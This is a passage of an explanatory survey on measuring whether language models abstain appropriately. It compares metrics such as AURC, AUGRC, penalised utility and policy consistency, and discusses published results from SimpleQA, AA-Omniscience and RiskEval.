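- movement, which means lowering coverage when the prompt asks for more caution
- placement, which means putting the cut-off at the stated threshold.

B can move but cannot rank. C hardly moves. D ranks well, but its cut-off sits at 0.9 whatever the prompt says.

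Two baselines help in judging a model's ranking. With random abstention, precision equals forced-answer accuracy at every coverage. With perfect ranking, the model accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the formula for perfect ranking in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If a is forced-answer accuracy and c is coverage, precision is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. When a = 0.5, a perfect ranker has 100% precision at 50% coverage and 62.5% precision at 80% coverage.

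At 50% coverage, A's precision of 75% is only halfway between the two baselines, even though A makes the best possible use of the information it has. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is sometimes wrong, and A cannot predict when. Perfect ranking is therefore an upper bound that even an ideal model may not reach. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to causes including noise that no model could remove, the model's limited capacity, errors in ranking and small samples.

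The curves also show why ranking and placement are separate. If someone rescales a model's confidence scores without changing their order, the curve of precision against coverage stays the same. Suppose a model reports the square of its true chance of being right, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 on the squared scores lets through only answers with a true chance above 0.71, so coverage is 29% instead of 50%. In image-recognition experiments, Rabanser and Papernot found that a common way of rescaling confidence improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap to perfect ranking. Combining five separately trained networks, which changes the order, narrowed it more.

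Papers often plot precision against coverage. This plot has no axis for the threshold t, so it cannot show placement. A and D lie on the same line, although D is far too cautious at two of the four levels. Plotting precision and coverage separately against t shows all three abilities.

A cut-off can also be gradual. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fitted a decision rule to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and marked the thresholds at which it abstained 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. These thresholds differed, whereas with a sharp cut-off they would be the same. The fitted rule also gave too little weight to the model's confidence, since one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 of a point of threshold. If the prompt raised the threshold by 20 points, the model needed about 30 points more confidence to be as willing to answer as before.

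A blurred cut-off looks like poor ranking on the curves. A model with A's evenly spread chances might, when told t = 0.5, answer each question with a probability equal to its chance of being right. Its coverage would still be 50%, but its precision would be 67% instead of 75%. Asking the same questions several times can help separate the two faults, because a model with a blurred cut-off will answer the same question on some tries and not on others.

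### Area under the risk–coverage curve

Researchers often reduce a curve to one number, most commonly the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. This is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage as answers are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. Lower values are better. A's selective risk at coverage c is c/2, which gives an AURC of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random abstention and about 0.15 for perfect ranking. Excess AURC subtracts the area for perfect ranking, which leaves about 0.10 for A.

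AURC does not take the stated threshold into account. D's results lie on the same straight line as A's (a risk of 5% at 10% coverage and 50% at full coverage), so the area under both lines is the same over the same range of coverage. AURC can therefore help compare confidence scores, but it cannot establish behavioural calibration.

AURC also gives great weight to a few confident mistakes, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage, even when the system has accepted only a handful of answers. With 1,000 answers, it adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. In one comparison on a set of images, AURC favoured the system with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking, because the better system made a few very confident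 errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A question set with some wrong reference answers could cause the same problem, since a good model would confidently give the true answer and be penalised heavily for it.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors by all questions instead of by the questions answered. They call the resulting area AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". An error at the top now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. If a is forced-answer accuracy and q is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, then

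AUGRC = (1 − q) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For A, q is 5/6, which gives an AUGRC of 0.167, compared with 0.25 for random abstention and 0.125 for perfect ranking. The choice of measure can affect which ways of scoring confidence rank highest. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 of them on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

Any single area can also hide a curve that slopes the wrong way. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested a system in which a language model splits a scientific question into conditions and a separate model checks each one against the evidence. The system withholds an answer when the resulting confidence score is low. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the error rate of the version built on Flan-T5 rose from 44% when it answered everything to 45.1% at 90% coverage and 46.3%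 at 80%. The system was discarding its better answers first, since about 65% of the first fifth it withheld were right. Yet its AURC was 0.389, which looks like an improvement on the 44% error rate.

All six versions had a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at full coverage on this set. The areas were lower only because the error rate fell at much lower coverage. Llama 3.3 70B also had a better AURC than DeepSeek (0.429 against 0.444), although its error rate was higher at both 80% and 90% coverage. Someone who needed most questions answered and chose by AURC would therefore have picked the less accurate model for that purpose.

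### Precision at matched coverage

A narrower comparison holds coverage fixed. Zhang and colleagues compare a cautious model, which answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, with a bolder one, which answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The bolder model has the higher accuracy (72% against about 5%), and the cautious one has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%). Neither rate shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the bolder model might also reach 99% precision if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The fair test is to compare the two models' precision at that coverage.

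At 50% coverage, A has a precision of 75% and B has 50%, and the difference comes entirely from which questions each one answers. A and D have the same precision at 10% coverage, which confirms that D can rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. C's coverage never falls below 96%, where even an ideal ranker with C's accuracy would reach a precision of only 52%, so the comparison shows almost nothing about C. To match coverage, the tester usually needs a confidence score for at least one of the systems in order to move its cut-off. Matching also means that the comparison no longer tests whether a system's coverage was right for the stated threshold.

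Zhang and colleagues split the selective risk at a given coverage c into parts:

risk = r/c − g − ((1 − c)/c) × d

Here r is the error rate before any abstention. g is the net number of wrong answers the system has corrected, divided by the number of questions it answers, and d is the share of declined questions on which the original answer was wrong. For A at t = 0.5, r/c is 1, g is 0 and d is 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.25. For B, d is 0.5, so the risk stays at 0.5.

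The formula is useful for instructed runs because a strict prompt may change the answers themselves, for example by making the model reason for longer. Precision then rises partly because the answers are better, and g measures this improvement. The tester calculates g by comparing the answers at the strict level with those at t = 0.

### Utility at each threshold

The penalised score, or utility, takes account of coverage, precision and the stated threshold together. Per question it equals

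utility = coverage × (precision − t)/(1 − t)

For A at t = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.25, or 250 points on 1,000 questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without the division by 1 − t, so a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. In both versions, utility is positive only if precision exceeds t. Abstaining on every question scores 0, so a model with a negative score would have done better by not answering at all.

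This baseline is hard to meet. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, so their coverage fell, as it should. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 their precision was still below the threshold, which made their scores negative.

Each fault in the example lowers utility. At t = 0.5, A scores 250, B scores 0, C scores 10 and D scores 90, while always abstaining scores 0. A real test has no A for comparison, and a high score may come from knowledge alone, so another baseline is useful. At t = 0.5, a model with forced-answer accuracy a that answered every question would score a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 per question. This table compares that figure with the scores that Kalai and colleagues report.

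| Model | Accuracy at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 if it answered everything | Actual score at t = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Gemini had by far the highest score but gained the least compared with answering every question. It had fewer errors to avoid, so the gains don't rank the models' judgement fairly either, but they show how much of Gemini's lead came from knowing more answers.

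Averaging utility over several thresholds is also a problem because the result depends on the scoring scale. C's score at t = 0.9 is −3.75 per question with penalties and −0.375 in the version used by Terven and colleagues. An average of the penalised scores would mainly reflect performance at the strictest level. Terven and colleagues also warn against pooling the runs before applying the formula with the average threshold. With their scoring, A earns 0.125 per question at t = 0.5 and 0.005 at t = 0.9, an average of 0.065. Pooling the two runs gives a coverage of 30%, a precision of 78% and a mean threshold of 0.7, for which the formula returns only 0.025. The safest course is to report utility separately at each threshold, next to the scores for abstaining on everything and answering everything.

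### Signal-to-noise gain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio. They average the right answers and the wrong answers separately over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, then divide the first average by the second. To get the signal-to-noise gain, they divide this ratio by the ratio at t = 0 and take the logarithm of the result.

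For the ideal curve, right answers average 1/3 of all questions and wrong answers 1/6, a ratio of 2. The ratio at t = 0 is 1, so the gain is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. B's gain is 0, as it should be for random abstention. But if D stays in its cautious mode at every threshold above 0, it has 95 right answers for every 5 wrong ones. Its ratio is then 19 and its gain 2.94, more than four times the ideal model's gain.

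Signal-to-noise gain fails here because it does not penalize a model for withholding right answers. A model could raise its gain without limit by answering only a few questions that it never gets wrong. Wu and colleagues trained two models, and the one with the higher gain on a set of mathematics problems (1.32 against 1.15) was worse both at ranking its answers and at stating its chance of being right. Gain therefore has to be read alongside coverage.

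### The paired conditions

Wu and colleagues also set two conditions that a model should meet at each threshold:

- among the questions it answers, the share it gets right is above t
- among the questions it declines, the share it would have got right is below t.

The second condition uses the forced answers from t = 0. It is meant to identify models that are too cautious, which precision alone cannot do.

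A passes both conditions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. B fails because its precision never rises above 50%. C fails at 0.75 and 0.9 but passes at 0.5, where 50.5% of its answers are right and it would have got only 5 of its 20 declined questions right. The conditions do not detect D's excessive caution. D passes at all three thresholds because its precision is 95% and it would have got only 405 of its 900 declined questions right (45%), which is below the lowest threshold.

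The evenly spread case shows how loose the two conditions are. Suppose the prompt states a threshold t, but the model answers only when its confidence is above s. The answers it gives are right (1 + s)/2 of the time, and those it withholds would have been right s/2 of the time. Both conditions hold whenever s is between 2t − 1 and 2t.

| Stated threshold | Cut-offs that pass both conditions |
|---|---|
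| 0.5 | Any between 0 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Any between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.9 | Any between 0.8 and 1 |

Suppose a model is told to use a cutoff of 0.5 but answers whenever its chance of being right is above 0.3. It answers 700 of the 1,000 questions and gets 455 (65%) right. It would have got 45 (15%) of the other 300 right, so both conditions hold comfortably. But it has answered 200 questions on which its chance was between 0.3 and 0.5, getting 80 right and 120 wrong, so it scores 210 instead of the 250 it would have scored with a cutoff of 0.5.

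The conditions miss a misplaced cut-off because they average over everything the model answers and everything it declines, while the misplacement affects only questions near the threshold. A closer check takes levels ten points apart and uses only the questions that the model answers at one level and declines at the next. If the model answers a question at 50% and declines it at 60%, its chance of being right should be between 50% and 60%. Over many such questions, the share of forced answers that are right should fall in the same range. If the model always set its cut-off 20 points too low, about 35% would be right.

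This check needs a large test. With 1,000 questions and evenly spread chances, only 100 fall in each ten-point band, and the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Unlike this check, policy consistency, regret and the Behavioral Alignment Score use the confidence that the model states.

### One sweep or separate runs?

Two methods produce these curves, and the results can look the same. In the first, a sweep, a system answers every question once, gives each answer a confidence score, and then applies a series of cut-offs to the same scores. Any answer that passes a cut-off of 0.9 must also pass one of 0.5. The questions answered at a higher cut-off are therefore always a subset of those answered at a lower one, so coverage can never rise as the cut-off rises.

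Separate instructed runs have no such guarantee, because the model decides again in each run whether to answer. It may decline a question at t = 0.5 and answer it at t = 0.9, which a model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right should not do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, counted such reversals in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short questions and five thresholds. The share of questions with at least one reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% and averaged 13.5%.

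The totals don't show reversals, where a model answers a question it declined at a lower caution level. Models A and B could have the same precision and both answer 500, 250 and 100 of 1,000 questions at the three caution levels above 0. But if A always keeps its safest answers and B chooses at random at each level, A will have no reversals and B will have them on about 200 questions. The share of questions with reversals is easy to compute from the raw results and belongs next to the curves.

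Reversals do not always reflect a fault in the model. Moon cautions that the stated threshold may itself change the model's confidence, and that noise in its decisions may add to the count. The results also depend heavily on the grading rule. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence of a reply, the share was 32% to 54% for versions of OLMo 3 and at most 2.3% for the other models.

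Area measures such as AURC suit sweeps, which give a risk at every coverage, but instructed runs give only a few points. D's four runs give two distinct points, and none of C's runs has coverage below 96%, so an area computed for either would mostly reflect how the tester joined or extended the points.

When confidence scores are available, drawing both curves for the same model is useful. The sweep shows how well the scores rank the model's answers, and the instructed runs show what the model does when given a threshold. If a sweep of C's scores matched A's curve, the problem would be how C responds to the prompt, and applying an external cut-off to its scores could correct it.

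## What does accuracy alone miss?

Accuracy is coverage times precision, so very different models can have the same accuracy. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has the same 30% accuracy as one that answers only 30% of the questions and gets them all right. Out of 100 questions, the first gives 70 wrong answers and the second gives none. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because wrong answers and abstentions both count as zero, and scoring them the same way rewards guessing.

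### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses on questions where it would have abstained cannot lower its accuracy, and any right guess raises it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader scores every response 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. The proof assumes that at least one answer in a finite list of possible answers scores 1. The probabilities the model assigns to each answer being right must therefore add up to at least 1. With n possible answers, the most likely one has an expected score of at least 1/n, which is more than an abstention earns.

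A guess at an unknown birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses 3,650 of them will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. Compared with not answering, the right guesses raise its accuracy and the wrong ones leave it unchanged. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that, when unsure, one reports its uncertainty and the other guesses. The model that guesses gets the higher score.

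If every guess at a question would be wrong, guessing and abstaining both score 0. Abstaining scores higher only if the answer key lists it as correct, as it does for some questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA. One describes two people fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the description.

Better models will not entirely remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's summary of the preprint that some real questions have no answer a model could find, whatever its size or access to search. On an easy test, though, a model may get nearly everything right and have little left to guess at.

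### How do popular benchmarks treat abstention?

Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common this kind of scoring was. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, rank models on a benchmark of their own. Together they use ten benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test academic knowledge
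- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which test mathematics
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as avoiding commas
- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems
- WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests.

Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues conclude from this wording that "I don't know" could score below a reply with invented facts. They did not test how graders apply the scale.

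Ten benchmarks are a small share of those that exist. HELM alone has hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues chose these ten because they attract attention, and developers report scores on them. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

The survey shows what the scores reward, but it doesn't establish that this reward makes models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, because developers use these scores to choose their data, algorithms and final models. That is plausible, but the incentive can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its tendency to abstain lowered its accuracy.

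### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without saying how they would score the answers, then with an instruction to guess when unsure. The coverage and precision figures here are calculated from the shares they report.

| Prompt | Model | Right (accuracy) | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
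| No scoring stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 37% | 43% |
| No scoring stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% | 21% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 99% | 22% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 100% | 20% |

In the first pair of runs, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. It gave about 200 more right answers but also about 2,400 more wrong ones, or 12 extra errors for each extra right answer. o4-mini therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.08 of the credit for a right one. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 0.08, and few people would want a factual answer with an 8% chance of being right.

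When both models had to guess, the ranking reversed and GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points. Both differences are statistically significant. So the first accuracy figures were misleading even as a measure of knowledge, because they also depended on how willing each model was to guess.

The extra answers also suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Its coverage rose by about 62 points and its accuracy by 5.8 points. If it did as well as before on the questions it had already answered, it got only about 9% of the additional ones right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to answer.

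This does not show that GPT-5-mini is better at judging its own answers, since o4-mini might do as well at the same coverage. The test also cannot establish whether GPT-5-mini abstained often enough, because the prompt included no threshold. Its precision was 43%, so it was still wrong more often than right when it answered.

Kalai and colleagues had earlier quoted figures for the same comparison from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. In that run, GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of questions and answered 22% correctly, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and answered 24% correctly. These figures differ from those in the table, but o4-mini again had slightly higher accuracy and far more errors.

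### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

The same conflict arises when a developer considers adding a safeguard to a model. Kalai and colleagues tested one on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
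3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If they aren't, it abstains.

A model should give the same answer each time if it knows a fact, but its answer is likely to vary if it invents one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Comparing repeated answers will still miss an error that the model repeats.

This table shows the results under a closed rubric, first without the safeguard and then with it. The published scores with a penalty of 1 equal the right answers minus the wrong ones, so we can calculate the other columns to within rounding.

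| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 55% → 63% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy still fell for all four, because a safeguard that withholds answers without correcting them can only lower accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

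Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. These are the average scores per question, on the scale that deducts L points for each error.

| Model | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Every score rose, and the safeguard also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Some gains are only a point or two, but they are statistically significant because the comparison uses the same pair of answers to each question with and without the safeguard.

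The safeguard worked differently at L = 0. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so the model chose the better of the two answers in step 3. That choice produced the accuracy gains, and a developer could presumably get similar gains under a closed rubric by always choosing and never abstaining. The result therefore shows that a system can change its method to suit the scoring when the prompt states it, not that the original consistency check raises accuracy.

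The penalty also matters when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the closed-rubric answers, the safeguard raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21. The gains were smaller under the open rubric, which states the penalty in the prompt. Grok 4 scored 0.22 there without the safeguard, which left less to gain. A hidden penalty would therefore have been enough to make the safeguard worth adopting, but the developer would have had to accept lower accuracy. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved both accuracy and the penalised score.

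Claude Opus 4.5, like GPT-5-mini, shows that a model can score lower on accuracy because it abstains more. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose only from 49% to 50%. Most of the original 12-point gap between them therefore came from Claude abstaining more often. Even the remaining 4-point gap is not a careful ranking of the two models, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs.

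### Scores with a single setting

Several existing scores give credit for abstaining. SimpleQA, for example, uses "correct given attempted", which is the same as precision. This score clearly separates GPT-5-mini from o4-mini, but it has the opposite weakness to accuracy, because a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

Net score avoids both problems by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues cite its use in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the first pair of runs above, GPT-5-mini has a net score of about −5 and o4-mini about −56, which describes the two models much better than their accuracies do. But a penalty of 1 per wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, which is too strict for answering a pub quiz and too lax for recommending a drug dose.

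The best-known benchmark of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong)/all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as 0. The prompt tells the model to say when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Like other plain warnings, this sets no confidence threshold for answering, so a model that is 60% sure might abstain even though answering would raise its expected score.

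A model that abstained on every question would score 0. When the benchmark launched, that score would have ranked it fourth out of 37, since only three of the 36 tested models scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. They also note that no real model came close to doing this, since the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions.

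In their own results, the choice of penalty for wrong answers changes which model scores higher. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right and about 22% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Haiku scores higher, at about −6 compared with −10 for GPT-5. With the suggested penalty of 0.5, GPT-5 scores higher, at about 14 compared with 5 for Haiku. Both calculations use the same answers, and nothing in them shows which penalty is right.

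A test at one caution level gives one coverage value and one precision value per model. It can show that GPT-5 made more errors than Haiku under that prompt, but not whether GPT-5 would have abstained more if the prompt had demanded more certainty. GPT-5 did abstain more when Kalai and colleagues demanded more certainty.

### What AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, and its denominator is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

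wrong/(wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator is every response that was not fully correct. This rate differs from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, which other researchers also call the hallucination rate, and from the share of its answers that are wrong. The three can differ widely, as the SimpleQA results with no scoring stated show.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
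|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% |
| Questions answered (selective risk) | 57% | 79% |
| Responses that were not right | 25% | 97% |

The last row matches AA-Omniscience's definition. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It helps spot a model that almost never abstains, like o4-mini, but the lowest rate isn't the best target, since a model that always abstains has a rate of 0%. Model A in the previous section makes the best possible decisions at a threshold of 0.5 and still has a rate of 20%, because some answers that were worth giving turn out to be wrong.

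Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores with earlier ones. This table combines figures from the current page with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). A tilde marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

| Model and reasoning setting | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
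|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 79% | ~12% | ~57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | ~5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | ~65% | ~17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 48% | ~2% | 4% |

Fable has the highest net score and accuracy of any model on the page, but its hallucination rate is more than ten times Argon's. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning has the lowest rate, 4%, while at high reasoning its rate is 11%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate doesn't indicate wide knowledge.

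The best model again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, the same responses would give Argon about 29 points per 100 questions, Carbon about 16 and Fable about −29, reversing their order. But if the prompt stated the heavier penalty, Fable might withhold most of its doubtful answers and could then come first again. Artificial Analysis would have to run the questions at more than one caution level to find out.

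The denominator can also raise a model's hallucination rate when the model makes no new errors. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable correctly answered one on which it had previously abstained. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, because the same 12 errors would be divided by 20 responses instead of 21. This would slightly lower Fable's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models that gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answers would add 0.10 points through accuracy and subtract about 0.14 through the hallucination rate.

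## What does stated confidence alone miss?

A tester can ask a model to state its confidence in each answer and compare that with how often the model is right. The comparison shows whether the stated confidence is accurate, but not whether the model acts on it.

### Collecting and scoring stated confidence

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a probability in the same reply. A tester can also ask for the probability in a second turn, or ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each and keep the one with the highest. If the model states its confidence in words, such as "fairly sure", the tester needs a fixed table to convert them to numbers.

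Three measures are common.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE).** The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfect score is 0.
- **Brier score.** This is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
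- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures ranking only, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Three invented models each answer ten questions and get five right. Model E states 90% confidence for five answers, of which four are right, and 50% for the other five, of which one is right. Model F states 50% for every answer. Model G gives the same answers as E but states 100% where E states 90%, and 80% where E states 50%.

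| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| F | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

For E, the gaps are 0.1 in one bin and 0.3 in the other. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

F gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its ECE is perfect, but nobody can use those confidences to choose between its answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this problem. AUROC has the opposite weakness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same AUROC. E and G rank their answers identically, but a cut-off of 0.75 would let through five of E's answers and all ten of G's. With the matching penalty of 3 points per wrong answer,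 E would score 4 − 3 = 1 and G would score 5 − 15 = −10.

The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. Like the other two measures, however, it does not test whether the model would have withheld an answer if the prompt had asked for more caution.

### Two counterexamples

Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to accuracy, and most models had errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it. They argue that this figure is not a proper measure of hallucination, and give two extreme cases:

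- A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, the best possible.
- A model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%, the worst possible.

The Brier score is also 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, and since lower is better, it too ranks the first model higher. A test of behaviour reverses this ranking. If both models answer every question at a threshold of 0.9, the first loses 9 points per question and the second gains 1.

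A careful reader could use the first model's confidence numbers to see that every answer should be ignored, which is a point in favour of calibration error. Kalai and colleagues accept that such reports can be useful, but argue that many applications should withhold these answers because some users disregard low-confidence warnings. The counterexamples prove that calibration error and hallucination can diverge completely, but they don't show how often real models' decisions to answer conflict with their stated confidence. Measuring that requires recording confidence and decisions together.

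### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues did this in January 2026 with a framework called RiskEval. They gave ten models the penalty prompts described earlier and had them state their confidence and either answer or abstain on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. They used the threshold only afterwards, to judge the models' decisions.

The main measure is policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the threshold rule. The rule is applied to the model's stated confidence c instead of its true chance of being right.

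Normalised regret measures how far the inconsistent decisions are from the rule. If we take the model's stated confidence at face value, its expected score from answering is

c − L(1 − c) = (1 + L)(c − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so a decision that breaks the rule loses (1 + L) × |c − t| points. Dividing by 1 + L leaves |c − t|, the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. Decisions that follow the rule count as 0, and normalised regret is the average over all questions. For example, a model that states 70% for the station's opening year and answers at t = 0.9 loses 2 points, a normalised regret of 0.2 on that question.

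The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, and they continued to answer almost everything. Advising them in the prompt to abstain when unsure made almost no difference.

On the two harder benchmarks, policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and dropped sharply from 10 upwards. Stable behaviour would also produce this drop, which Wang and colleagues describe as a transition into unstable behaviour. A model that always answers and always states 85% confidence is consistent at a penalty of 5, where the threshold is 0.83, and inconsistent at a penalty of 10, where the threshold is 0.91.

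Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's decisions with the ones the rule gives for its stated confidence. This table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide the scores by 1 + L, so they equal coverage × (precision − t).

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied |
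|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
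| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
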